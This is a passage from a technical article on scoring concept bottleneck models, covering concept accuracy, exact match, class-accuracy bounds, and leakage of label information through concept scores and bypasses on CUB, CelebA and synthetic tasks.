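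On those photographs, aiming for the wrong score can greatly reduce the chance of an exact match. Suppose there is a 49% chance that all 112 concepts are absent, and the other 51% is spread evenly over the 112 vectors in which exactly one concept is absent. Each concept is then present with 50.5% probability, so the marginal mode marks all 112 as present. That vector never occurs, so its chance of an exact match is 0%, compared with 49% for the all-absent vector.

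The joint mode can do just as badly on concept accuracy. Suppose the possible concept vectors are the same 112 with one concept absent, plus the all-present and all-absent vectors. All 114 are about equally likely, with the all-absent vector very slightly ahead. Predicting the all-absent vector gives the best chance of an exact match, about 0.9%, but gets only about 2% of the concepts right on average, compared with 98% for the all-present vector.

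These distributions are artificial, and Wu and Zhu argue that theory of this kind exaggerates the conflict when there are few labels. Such theory assumes that the true probabilities are known and that a model can represent any function, but neither is true for a real model trained on limited data. Wu and Zhu derived error guarantees for two ways of training a restricted class of models. The first adds up the loss over separate labels, and its guarantee for subset loss weakens in proportion to the number of labels. The second uses only the worst label of each input. Its guarantee weakens more slowly, with the square root of the number of labels, but its loss is harder to reduce during training.

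With few labels, then, training on separate labels may also be the better way to get whole vectors right. Wu and Zhu tested this with linear models on six standard datasets and measured exact match:

| Dataset | Labels | Trained on separate labels | Trained on the worst label |
|---|---|---|---|
| image | 5 | 47.1% | 39.6% |
| emotions | 6 | 28.8% | 24.0% |
| scene | 6 | 62.8% | 51.5% |
| enron | 53 | 14.3% | 13.3% |
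| rcv1-subset1 | 101 | 7.9% | 11.1% |
| bibtex | 159 | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Training on separate labels did better on the three smallest label sets and worse on the two largest, though the margins on enron and bibtex are small. It also had the lower Hamming loss on all six datasets. The usual concept loss in a CBM sums errors over separate concepts. CUB has 112 concepts, which is in the range where this loss may reduce exact matches, but it is unclear how far results for linear models carry over to deep networks.

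CUB is unusual compared with the datasets in the same experiments. Wu and Zhu report Hamming losses for training on separate labels, and on every dataset the measured exact match is 1.1 to 1.8 times the value that the independence formula gives for those losses. For the standard CBM on CUB, the ratio is 22. One likely reason is that class-level labels leave at most 200 different concept vectors in CUB, out of about 5 × 10³³ possible ones.

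### Mutually exclusive concepts

Errors also cluster because many CUB concepts are alternatives, such as the separate concepts for each wing colour. A model that mistakes a grey wing for a brown one makes two errors, marking "brown wing" as present and "grey wing" as absent.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the 112 concepts were 28 questions with four possible answers each, and that every wrong answer produced two concept errors. At 96.4% concept accuracy, the model would make 4.03 concept errors per photograph, or 2.02 wrong answers out of 28, so it would answer 92.8% of the questions correctly. If the wrong answers were independent, it would predict every concept correctly for 0.928²⁸, or about 12%, of the photographs. That is far more than 1.6%, but only a third of what the standard CBM achieved.

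The scores can also easily conflict when concepts are mutually exclusive. Suppose that a wing is grey with 45% probability, brown with 40% and black with 15%. None of these reaches 50%, so a model that rounds each concept separately marks all three as absent. It makes one error whatever the true colour is, and never predicts the whole concept vector correctly.

If it marked the wing as grey instead, it would get all three concepts right 45% of the time and two wrong the rest of the time, an average of 1.1 errors. Its expected concept accuracy would fall from 66.7% to 63.3%, but its chance of an exact match would rise from 0% to 45%. A predictor that had to choose one colour could therefore have much higher overall concept accuracy than one that rounds each colour separately, with only slightly lower concept accuracy.

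### The energy-based model

Xu and colleagues designed the ECBM to use relations between concepts that separate predictions ignore. An energy is a number that measures how badly a combination of values fits together, so a lower energy means a better fit. The model starts with a pretrained image network, which turns the photograph x into a list of features. It also learns a vector for each species and two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". Three small networks use these to compute energies:

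- The class energy network scores how well a species y fits the photograph.
- The concept energy network scores how well each value of each concept fits the photograph, one concept at a time.
- The global energy network scores how well a whole concept vector c fits a species, without looking at the photograph.

A formula turns the energies into probabilities. For the class energy network, with M species, it is

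$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E_{class}(x, y)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_{class}(x, y_m)}}$$

Training lowers the energy of the true species and of each concept's true value relative to the alternatives. The global energy network is harder to train because it would require a sum over every combination of a concept vector and a species, about 10³⁶ on CUB. Xu and colleagues therefore compare the true combination with a sample of wrong ones.

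Once the networks are trained, the ECBM looks for the concept vector and species with the lowest total energy:

$$E_{joint}(x, c, y) = E_{class}(x, y) + \lambda_c E_{concept}(x, c) + \lambda_g E_{global}(c, y)$$

It can't try every combination, so it searches step by step:

1. It starts with provisional values between 0 and 1 for every concept and every species, with the species values adding up to 1.
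2. It computes the total energy of these values.
3. It changes all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the energy.
4. It repeats this until the values settle, then rounds each concept to 0 or 1 and picks the species with the highest value.

Suppose the photograph fits Kentucky warbler well but leaves some doubt about whether the breast is yellow. The global energy network should give a high energy to a Kentucky warbler without a yellow breast, which pushes the search towards marking the breast as yellow. In a standard CBM, the species prediction can't change the concepts, because the model computes them first. The class energy network also gives the ECBM a bypass, a route from the photograph to the species that doesn't go through the concepts.

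### Results on birds and animals

Xu and colleagues trained each model below five times with the same type of image network and averaged the scores. The last column, calculated from the others, is the average number of errors per photograph, K(1 − C), divided by the share of photographs with at least one error, 1 − O.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Overall concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Errors per wrong vector |
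|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 96.4% | 36.4% | 75.9% | 6.3 |
| CUB | CEM | 96.5% | 39.6% | 79.6% | 6.5 |
| CUB | ECBM | 97.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 10.5 |
| AwA2 | CBM | 97.9% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 9.1 |
| AwA2 | CEM | 97.8% | 79.6% | 90.8% | 9.2 |
| AwA2 | ECBM | 97.9% | 85.4% | 91.2% | 12.2 |

On CUB, the ECBM's concept accuracy is only 0.9 points higher than the CBM's, but its overall concept accuracy is almost twice as high. On AwA2, the two models have the same concept accuracy, but the ECBM's overall concept accuracy is five points higher. On CelebA, which has few concepts, the ECBM's lead over the best baseline in overall concept accuracy is much smaller.

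Overall concept accuracy also varied much more between training runs than concept accuracy did. Across the five runs on CUB, the CBM's standard deviation was 7.0 points for overall concept accuracy and 0.2 points for concept accuracy. The CEM's were 5.2 and 0.2 points. The CEM's 3.2-point lead over the CBM in overall concept accuracy could therefore easily be noise, but the ECBM's 35-point lead could not.

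The ECBM gets fewer vectors wrong than the CBM, but its wrong vectors contain more errors. On CUB, it makes 25% fewer errors (3.0 per photograph against 4.0) but has 55% fewer wrong vectors. If it had made 6.3 errors per wrong vector, like the CBM, about 48% of its vectors would have been wrong, and its overall concept accuracy would have been about 52%. By this reckoning, some 16 points of its lead come from making fewer errors, and the other 19 from having them on fewer photographs. On AwA2, both models make 1.8 errors per photograph, so the ECBM's whole lead comes from having its errors on fewer photographs.

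An ECBM's list of concepts for a bird is therefore more likely to be entirely correct, but a wrong list is likely to contain several errors. These errors may not look odd. By the base-rate estimate above, a typical CUB species has about 23 of the 112 concepts. If two similar species have 23 concepts each and share 18, they differ in ten, so a list with ten errors for one species could be entirely correct for the other. One would expect such errors from a model that recognises a species and fills in its concepts.

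Overall concept accuracy can fall much more than concept accuracy when image backgrounds change. Xu and colleagues also ran the ECBM on the pictures in which Koh and colleagues had pasted birds onto new backgrounds. Its concept accuracy was 94.5%, 2.8 points lower than on ordinary photographs, but its overall concept accuracy was 41.6%, almost 30 points lower. The extra errors came from getting more vectors wrong, as the model still made about 10.5 errors per wrong vector.

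### Correlation between concepts as an explanation

Xu and colleagues take higher overall concept accuracy as a sign that a model can find hidden correlations between concepts. They conclude that the ECBM captures these correlations and uses one correctly predicted concept to correct others. In slides from April 2024, they give the same explanation for the ECBM's lead in overall concept accuracy.

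The ECBM's global energy network was built to learn which concepts go together, and there is some evidence that it does. For the black-and-white warbler, Xu and colleagues compared the model's estimated probability of one concept given another with the true probability, across 20 concepts, and the average error was below 0.01. But class-level labels make this an easy test. Every concept is either always present or always absent within a species, so a model only has to learn which concepts the species has.

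Overall concept accuracy alone can't establish that a model scores well because it models relations between concepts, since errors can cluster for other reasons. The standard CBM has no network for these relations, yet it predicts 22 times as many complete concept vectors correctly as it would if its errors were independent. Differences in difficulty between images, mutually exclusive concepts and shared image features can all make errors cluster.

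It is also unclear how much of the ECBM's lead comes from its search. When Xu and colleagues removed the class energy network, which links the photograph directly to the species, overall concept accuracy on CUB was still 68.0%, so that network accounts for only about three points of the lead. They didn't test the concept energy network without the global one, a comparison that would show how much the relations between concepts add.

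The paper also tests 14 other settings for the weights of the three energies. All of them gave an overall concept accuracy of 67.9% or 68.0%, compared with 71.3% for the default, and it isn't clear why. By default, the global energy has a weight of 0.01 and the other two have a weight of 1. Cutting the global energy's weight to 0.0001 gave 67.9%. If the search relied heavily on the global energy network to correct concepts, this cut should have lowered accuracy more. The network may matter mostly during training, when it also shapes the concept vectors that the concept energy network uses, but this experiment doesn't settle the question.

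Read (2022), in *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer*, points out that multi-label models that predict labels jointly often beat models that predict them separately, even on scores that don't require knowledge of how the labels depend on each other. That advantage must come from something else, such as the extra capacity of a larger model. This applies most directly to concept accuracy. Exact match generally does reward knowledge of dependence, but part of a joint model's lead on it could still come from other advantages.

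In *EQ-CBM*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2024) also tested the ECBM on CUB, using a smaller image network. They measured 96.5% concept accuracy and 77.1% class accuracy, compared with 96.2% and 79.0% for a CEM. The ECBM kept a small lead in concept accuracy but lost its lead in class accuracy. The paper doesn't report overall concept accuracy, which the bounds place anywhere between 0% and 96.5% for the ECBM, so these results don't show whether the ECBM's largest advantage held up.

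### Scores between the two extremes

Hüllermeier and colleagues criticise both Hamming loss and subset loss as extreme. Hamming loss is often close to zero because most labels are absent, which leaves little room for differences between models. Subset loss is usually high when there are many labels, and it treats one wrong label the same as a hundred. They propose a class of losses between the two, which give credit for getting groups of labels right together.

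A simple member of this class gives equal weight to every possible group of k concepts. A photograph's score is the share of those groups in which the model gets every concept right. For a photograph with e errors, this is

$$S_k = \binom{K - e}{k} \Big/ \binom{K}{k}$$

With k = 1, averaging this over the photographs gives concept accuracy. With k = K, it gives overall concept accuracy. For 112 concepts, a value in between such as k = 10 gives these scores:

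| Errors in the vector | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 91.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 68.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 37.6% | 0% |

The score in the middle column separates a vector with one error from a vector with ten much more clearly than concept accuracy does, and exact match doesn't separate them at all. However, the choice of k is somewhat arbitrary, and the score can't be computed from published accuracies because it depends on how many photographs have one error, how many have two, and so on. A histogram of errors per photograph would give these counts, and researchers could also compute both concept accuracy and overall concept accuracy from it.

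## Class accuracy

In the four-image example, Model B predicted every species correctly even though each of its predicted concept vectors contained an error, because its label predictor's rule could still give the right species with one concept wrong. Class accuracy therefore depends on the rule that maps concepts to labels as well as on the predicted concepts. It also depends on the concept list, because no rule can separate two classes whose listed concepts are identical.

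### A lower bound from overall concept accuracy

Suppose a label predictor f meets two conditions. It receives only the rounded concept vector, and it returns the right label for every input when it receives that input's true vector. Then

$$A_{acc} \ge C_{overall}$$

To prove this, suppose the predicted vector for input $j$ is correct, so $\hat{c}^{(j)} = c^{(j)}$. By the first condition, the model's label is $f(\hat{c}^{(j)}) = f(c^{(j)})$, which equals $y^{(j)}$ by the second condition. Every input that counts towards overall concept accuracy therefore counts towards class accuracy. Inputs with wrong vectors may also get the right label, which can only raise class accuracy.

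A related identity holds for any model, whether or not it meets the conditions:

$$A_{acc} - C_{overall} = P(\text{label right, vector wrong}) - P(\text{label wrong, vector right})$$

Inputs with both right count towards both scores and cancel out. The two conditions make the last term zero.

The standard CBM on CUB has a class accuracy of 75.9% and an overall concept accuracy of 36.4%. It must therefore predict the right species even though its concept vector is wrong on at least 39.5% of photographs, which is at least 62% of the photographs with wrong vectors. Either a label predictor that tolerates a few concept errors or one that gets information about the species from somewhere other than the concept values would produce this result, and the gap between the two accuracies isn't enough to distinguish them.

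A shortfall is easier to interpret. If class accuracy is below overall concept accuracy, at least one of the two conditions must be false. There are three ways for this to happen:

- The label predictor receives unrounded scores, and these mislead it even though they round to the right values.
- The label predictor has learned the wrong label for some true concept vectors.
- Some inputs have the same true concept vector but different labels, so no rule can get all of them right.

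### The shortfall on CelebA

Xu and colleagues found a shortfall on CelebA for every model they scored on all three accuracies. The last two columns, calculated from concept accuracy, give the overall concept accuracy expected if errors were independent across six or eight concepts.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Overall concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Independent errors, 6 concepts | Independent errors, 8 concepts |
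|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 83.7% | 38.1% | 24.6% | 34.4% | 24.1% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 86.7% | 47.3% | 29.9% | 42.5% | 31.9% |
| CEM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 31.9% |
| ECBM | 87.6% | 47.8% | 34.3% | 45.2% | 34.7% |

The CBM's class accuracy is 13.5 points below its overall concept accuracy, so at least 13.5% of the faces have a correct concept vector but a wrong label. These are more than a third of the faces with correct concept vectors.

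The likely cause is that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left two attributes off the concept list when they built the task. They state in their appendix that the label depends on both, and *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), a later paper on CEMs, uses the same setup. Two faces can therefore share all six concept values and still belong to different classes, so the second condition fails with any label predictor.

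This explanation assumes that Xu and colleagues also used six concepts, although their text describes eight. With all eight, a correct concept vector would determine the class, so the label predictor would have to be the source of the shortfall. The scores fit six concepts better. For the four models, overall concept accuracy is 6% to 11% higher than independent errors would give with six concepts, but 38% to 58% higher than they would give with eight. The CBM's class accuracy is also close to the 25.1% that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured for a similar model in the six-concept setting. Neither comparison is conclusive, since concept errors can cluster, as they do on CUB.

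The two missing attributes could have lowered class accuracy even more. If each split the faces evenly and was independent of the other six, a correct concept vector would leave four equally likely classes, and a CBM with 38.1% of its vectors correct would get about 10% of the labels right. It gets 24.6%, so it must have some information about the missing attributes. Some of that information may come from the six concepts themselves. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* reports that only 230 of the 256 classes occur in the training images and that their sizes are very unequal, so some combinations of attributes are much more common than others. The rest of the information may come from the unrounded concept scores.

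Some papers also use the name CelebA for an easier task. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) uses both the version with 256 classes and one with 64 classes made from its six concepts. A correct concept vector determines the class only in the 64-class version, so class accuracies from the two versions aren't comparable.

### Rules that tolerate errors

Suppose the true vectors of any two classes differ in at least d positions, and the label predictor picks the class with the nearest vector. If the predicted vector has e errors, it differs from its own class's vector in e positions and from any other class's vector in at least d − e. The label is therefore right whenever e is less than d/2. In the four-image example, d was 3, so the label was still right after one error.

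This guarantee is quite pessimistic. An error matters for the choice between two classes only if it is in a concept where they differ, because an error anywhere else moves the predicted vector equally far from both. If two similar species differ in ten concepts, the predicted vector is closer to the wrong one only when more than five of those ten predictions are wrong. The standard CBM makes about four errors per photograph on CUB, spread over 112 concepts, so a tolerant rule could explain much of its surplus.

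Checking a Sudoku board leaves much less room for concept errors. Skirzyński and colleagues generated images of completed 9 × 9 boards, half of them valid, and trained CBMs to recognise the valid ones. Each of the 27 concepts covers one row, column or block, and is present if that part of the board contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The label is the logical AND of all 27, so one wrong concept prediction makes a valid board look invalid.

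The images have typeset starting digits and handwritten answers. The handwriting is legible at 50 pixels per cell and hard to read at 10.

| | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Concept accuracy | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with at least one wrong concept | 25.4% | 58.7% |
| Boards that are valid but look invalid | 10% | 28% |

Lower resolution reduced concept accuracy by about five points, but it raised the share of boards with a wrong concept from a quarter to more than half. The errors were clustered, since independent errors would have put a wrong concept on 50% of boards at the higher resolution and 89% at the lower one. One misread digit can affect its row, column and block, so three concept errors often have a single cause. If each of the 81 digits were misread independently, 22% of boards would have at least one wrong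 digit at the higher resolution and 59% at the lower one, which is close to the observed shares of boards with a wrong concept.

The last row of the table gives the class accuracy that a strict AND rule would have. The rule would reject 20% of valid boards at the higher resolution and 56% at the lower one, which is 10% and 28% of all boards, since half of the boards are valid. Invalid boards are much less likely to be misclassified, because they break at least two constraints and the rule rejects a board if the model detects just one violation. If the rule never accepted an invalid board, class accuracy would be about 90% at the higher resolution and 72% at the lower one. Overall concept accuracy is 74.6% and 41.3%, so the inequality holds by a wide margin, all of which comes from invalid boards.

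If each of K concepts is wrong independently with probability ε, an AND rule rejects a valid board with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^K. At an error rate of 2.5%, this is 50% for 27 concepts and 70% for the 48 concepts of a 16 × 16 board. Adding concepts can make a nearest-class rule more robust to concept errors, because the classes may then differ in more positions, but it makes an AND rule more likely to reject valid inputs.

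Skirzyński and colleagues also let the models leave uncertain boards to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the boards the models labelled. The standard CBM labelled 79.8% of boards at the higher resolution and 58.8% at the lower one. An ordinary network labelled less than 5% at either resolution, possibly because it had to learn the whole validity rule at once.

### Rules that the label predictor does not learn

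The second condition can fail even when the concepts fully determine the label, because the label predictor still has to learn the rule that links them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this with a task whose inputs are two random numbers between 0 and 1. Each number has its own concept, which is present if the number is above 0.5. The label is 1 if exactly one concept is present, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR).

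The CBMs had a class accuracy of about 51% whether they passed 0s and 1s or sigmoid scores to the label predictor, although their concept accuracy was similar to that of the other models. Their label predictor was a single linear layer, which adds up evidence from each concept separately. In XOR, the presence of one concept is evidence for the label 1 only if the other is absent. The four combinations are equally common, so the evidence cancels out and the training loss is lowest when the layer ignores both concepts. The CEM, whose linear layer receives learned vectors instead of single numbers, reached 99.2%.

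A less extreme failure occurred on the Sudoku boards. Skirzyński and colleagues gave each trained label predictor the true values of all 27 concepts and measured the probability it gave that an invalid board was valid. This probability should be 0, but for the standard CBM it averaged 0.89 when the board broke two constraints, 0.77 when it broke three and 0.54 when it broke four. One possible reason is that when a board breaks two constraints, the other 25 concepts still count as evidence that it is valid.

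A researcher can test the label predictor separately by giving it the true concept vectors of a test set and measuring its class accuracy. If that accuracy is low even though no two classes share a vector, the fault lies in the label predictor, not in the concept predictor or the concept list.

### Concepts missing from the list

If the label depends on something that isn't on the concept list, a label predictor that receives only the true concept values can't do better than choosing the most common label for each vector. Its class accuracy is at most

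$$A_{max} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\max_{y} P(y \mid c)$$

where P(c) is the share of inputs with concept vector c, and P(y | c) is the share of those inputs that have label y.

In another artificial task from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, each input depends on three hidden numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on 0. The three concepts record whether each number is positive, and the label records whether the first two add up to more than 0. If those two have the same sign, the concepts determine the label. If they have opposite signs, the label depends on which is further from 0, which the concepts don't record, so the best guess is right half the time. Each case occurs half the time, so the limit on class accuracy from the concepts alone is 75%. The CBM that passes only 0s and 1s scored 77.8%, which is within the sampling error of a test set of 600 inputs. The CBM with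 sigmoid scores reached 98.4%, because an unrounded score can also reflect how far a number is from 0.

Skirzyński and colleagues built a more realistic case with pictures of fictional robots, which are either Glorps or Drents. The type depends on a score:

- A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points.
- Pointy feet add 8 points, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2.
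- The total has 16.5 subtracted from it, and a robot with a positive score is almost always a Glorp. Only the 8% of robots with a score of +0.5 or −0.5 have a noticeable chance, 11%, of being the other type.

A model given every feature could classify 99% of the robots correctly. The first concept list includes every feature except elbows. If all combinations of features are equally common, elbows determine which side of zero the score falls on for about 16% of the robots, and the best guess for those robots is right 55% of the time. This limits class accuracy with this list to about 93%. The CBM classified 92.0% of the robots correctly when every concept was set to its true value.

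The second list copies a mistake that human annotators could easily make. Feet come in ten types, five pointy and five flat, but only six occur in the training images. The list has a separate concept for each of those six types instead of one concept for "pointy feet". The test images contain all ten types equally often, so 40% of the test robots have feet that match no concept. All six foot concepts are correctly marked absent for these robots, so the concepts don't show the label predictor whether their feet are pointy.

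With every concept on this list set to its true value, the CBM was right on 77% of the robots with unseen feet and 92% of the rest. The 77% matches the limit almost exactly, again assuming that all combinations are equally common. Of every 32 robots, 12 have none, one, four or five of the five 6-point features. Their feet can't change the sign of their score, so the best guess is almost always right. For the other 20, the feet often decide the type, and the best guess is right about 64% of the time, which gives 77% overall.

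On all the test robots, the CBM with true concepts reached 85.7% class accuracy, compared with 88% for an ordinary network trained without concepts. Concept accuracy and overall concept accuracy would both have been 100%, because they measure only the listed concepts. If those concepts don't fully capture how the classes differ, only class accuracy is affected.

### Rare classes

Class accuracy has the same base-rate problem as concept accuracy. In a second version of the robot task, a robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, so 87.5% of the robots are Glorps. Skirzyński and colleagues found that, with the first concept list, the probabilistic CBM classified every robot as a Glorp and scored 87.5%. The standard CBM scored 83.9%, so it ranked lower on class accuracy than a model that never identified a Drent.

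Class imbalance is not much of a concern on CUB, which has about 59 photographs per species. A model that always predicted the same species would be right on roughly 0.5% of all the photographs. The classes in CelebA are far from equal in size, so papers that report class accuracy on it should also give the share of faces in the largest class.

### Predicting species from the true concepts

On CUB, how well the concepts determine the species depends on which labels are treated as the true concepts. Saralajew and colleagues point out that each species has a unique class-level concept vector. A label predictor given these vectors could identify every species correctly, so the concept list appears complete.

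Class accuracy is very different with instance-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from these labels without the photographs: logistic regression, a small neural network with two hidden layers, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The neural network did best, predicting the species correctly 37.5% of the time.

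One reason for the gap is that a bird's legs may be hidden behind a branch, or the bird may be a female whose plumage differs from most of the photographed birds. The class-level labels fill in such details by majority vote.

It is tempting to treat 37.5% as the highest class accuracy that an honest CBM could reach on CUB, but Saralajew and colleagues call it the centre of a "reference band" instead of a strict upper bound. They give two reasons:

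- The annotations contain mistakes, because only one crowdworker labelled each photograph. A good concept predictor could read some concepts more accurately than the annotator did, which would give the label predictor better evidence.
- Each annotation is a yes or a no, while a photograph shows degrees. A model could legitimately use how long a beak is or how bright a patch of yellow is, and two species with the same yes/no answers may differ in this way.

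The classifiers also had only about 30 training photographs per species, so a better method or more data might achieve higher accuracy with the same annotations. All three points suggest that the real limit is above 37.5%, but nobody knows by how much. A CBM with 45% class accuracy could easily be using only its concepts. Many published CBMs score above 70%, which needs an explanation but doesn't prove that anything is wrong with them.

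### Changed backgrounds

A high class accuracy may also depend on details of the test set unrelated to the birds. Koh and colleagues measured this with the pictures described earlier, in which they pasted birds onto new backgrounds and shuffled the backgrounds between species for the test. The table compares the error rates on these pictures with those on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Class error, ordinary | Class error, shuffled | Concept error, ordinary | Concept error, shuffled |
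|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The joint CBM's concept error of 6.9% means 7.7 wrong concepts per photograph, up from 3.5. This increase was enough to raise its class error by 28 points, so the model gets almost half of the species wrong even though its concept accuracy is still high at 93.1%. The label predictor could tolerate the few concept errors on ordinary photographs, but it seems to have been much less able to tolerate twice as many.

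The ordinary network had the lowest class error on ordinary photographs but by far the highest on the shuffled ones. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many species share each concept. In training, each species appeared against only one kind of background, so the background was a very good clue to the species. Each concept appeared against many kinds of background, so the background was a much poorer clue to the concept.

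They call this a toy experiment and don't expect every list of concepts to help. A concept such as "perches near water" would have been as easy to predict from the background as the species was. Rare concepts could also be vulnerable, because a concept that only ten species share appears against only ten kinds of background in training.

The joint CBM was four points more accurate than the independent CBM on ordinary photographs, but it had no advantage on the shuffled pictures. This may be because joint training adapted the concept scores partly to the backgrounds. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and the models for the two sets of pictures were trained separately, so the joint CBM may never have had an advantage on the pasted birds.

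## Correct labels that do not come from the stated concepts

A label predictor that receives only the true concept values can't exceed the class accuracy limit set by the concept list, but some CBMs do exceed it. The extra information may leak through the concept scores or reach the label predictor through a bypass around them. Either route can raise class accuracy without changing any yes/no concept prediction, which would leave concept accuracy and overall concept accuracy unchanged.

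### Scores of 0.61 and 0.74

Suppose species A and species B both have yellow breasts, so the true value of "yellow breast" is 1 for every photograph of either. A jointly trained CBM scores the concept 0.61 for photographs of A and 0.74 for photographs of B. Both scores round to 1, so the concept predictions are all correct.

The label predictor computes the evidence for B over A as 20 × (score − 0.675). This is −1.3 for the photographs of A and +1.3 for those of B, which the sigmoid function turns into a 21% and a 79% probability of B. The model therefore classifies every photograph correctly, even though the true concept values are the same for both species and can't distinguish them. Rounding the scores first would make the evidence 20 × (1 − 0.675) = 6.5 for every photograph, so the model would always predict B.

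A person who reads the concept list sees "yellow breast: present" in both cases and has no way to tell why the species differ.

The difference in any one score can be much less reliable than this. Suppose each of 112 scores tends to be slightly higher for one species than for the other, so that a guess based on a single score is right 55% of the time. If the guesses err independently, a majority vote over all 112 is right about 86% of the time.

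A bird expert might not object to this leakage if A's score were lower because its breast is a duller yellow, but probably would if the score were lower because A usually appears over water.

Mahinpei and colleagues described leakage through unrounded scores in 2021, and Havasi and colleagues studied it further in 2022. Researchers often treat rounding the scores as a cure. A comparison by Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, gives some idea of what rounding costs. They trained four CBMs on CUB, and all four had 95.6% concept accuracy. Their class accuracies were:

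| Input to the label predictor | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0s and 1s | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| Unrounded scores | 63.9% | 70.8% |

Unrounded scores helped only with joint training, where they added about six points. In independent training, the label predictor learns from true 0s and 1s, so it never learns to treat 0.61 and 0.74 differently. In joint training, it can learn to do so, and the label loss also pushes the two scores apart. The pattern was less clear on AwA2, where unrounded scores added 2.3 points with joint training and 1.6 with independent training.

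### The bypass in concept embedding models

In a standard CBM, whatever the label predictor knows about the photograph is somewhere in the K scores. In a CEM, it isn't, because the label predictor receives a blend of the "present" and "absent" vectors for each concept k:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}_k = \hat{p}_k\,\mathbf{c}_k^{+}(x) + (1 - \hat{p}_k)\,\mathbf{c}_k^{-}(x)$$

The displayed score is only the probability $\hat{p}_k$. Both vectors depend on the photograph x, so two photographs with the same score can produce different blends.

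Suppose each vector has two numbers, the "absent" vector is always (0, 0), and "yellow breast" has a score of 0.9 in two photographs. If the "present" vector is (1, 0) for the first photograph and (0, 1) for the second, the blends are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). A linear label predictor can assign these to different species. The two scores are identical even before rounding, so comparing them would not reveal the difference.

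CEMs usually have 16 numbers per vector, which makes 1,792 numbers for the 112 concepts of CUB. The concept loss applies only to the 112 concept probabilities, so the vectors can also hold any other information that helps predict the label.

Other models have a more visible bypass. A hybrid CBM adds unnamed units next to the concept scores and gives both to the label predictor. In the ECBM, the bypass is the class energy network. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a bypass, called a side channel, for problems where the concept list is incomplete. It splits the image features into one part for predicting concepts and another that goes to the label predictor, and it penalises reliance on the second part during training.

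### The probe audit

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of a model's class accuracy its displayed scores can account for. They trained a jointly trained CBM and a CEM on CUB, froze them, and fitted logistic regression probes to predict the species from different outputs of each model. They then defined three gaps:

- The bypass gap is the model's own class accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe on its unrounded concept scores.
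- The encoding gap is the accuracy of the probe on unrounded scores minus the accuracy of a probe on rounded scores.
- The embedding gap, which applies only to the CEM, is the accuracy of a probe on its internal vectors minus the accuracy of the probe on its unrounded scores.

The accuracies below are averages over three training runs.

| Concept labels | Model | Own class accuracy | Probe, unrounded scores | Probe, rounded scores | Probe, internal vectors |
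|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-level | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Instance-level | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |

With instance-level labels, the CEM has a bypass gap of 15.3 points and an embedding gap of 16.3 points. The probe on the vectors does about as well as the CEM, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors. This also suggests that logistic regression is a strong enough probe, at least when the information is easy to read.

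The CEM's rounded scores allow 38.8% class accuracy, close to the 37.5% that classifiers reached from the instance-level annotations. A reader who sees only which concepts the CEM marks as present therefore has about as much information about the species as the annotations contain. The CEM's own class accuracy is 29 percentage points higher than the rounded scores allow.

The probes on the scores were all linear. Some of the embedding gap could therefore come from information that the scores contain but a linear probe can extract only from the vectors. A small neural network fitted to the scores would help to check this.

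The standard CBM has almost no bypass gap with instance-level labels, as expected, because its label predictor receives only the concept scores. Its 3.6-point gap with class-level labels probably comes from differences in training, a possibility Saralajew and colleagues also mention. The label predictor was trained jointly with the rest of the model, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores. If these differences can produce a 3.6-point gap, they might also explain part of the CEM's 7.2-point gap with class-level labels, but they are unlikely to explain 15.3 points.

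A CBM with a small bypass gap may still predict the species from information other than the annotated concepts. The CBM's rounded scores support 52.1% class accuracy with instance-level labels, far above the 37.5% reference, so even its yes/no answers carry more information about the species than the annotators' answers do. Part of this difference may be legitimate, because a good concept predictor can be more reliable than one crowdworker. But the CBM also disagrees with the annotator on about 22 of the 112 concepts per photograph, and those disagreements can themselves identify the species, for example if the model marks "grey leg" as present in every photograph of one species, whatever the legs look like.

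With class-level labels, the encoding gaps are almost zero, at 0.1 points for the CEM and 0.6 for the CBM. Rounding removes little label information because each species has its own list of 0s and 1s, so a correctly rounded list identifies the species. Saralajew and colleagues use this to argue that rounding alone doesn't keep label information out of the scores.

The encoding gap can be negative. For the local-patch model with class-level labels, the probe reached 42.8% on unrounded scores and 46.0% on rounded ones. Rounding can't add information, so the gaps measure how easily a probe can use the information in the scores, not exactly how much information the scores contain.

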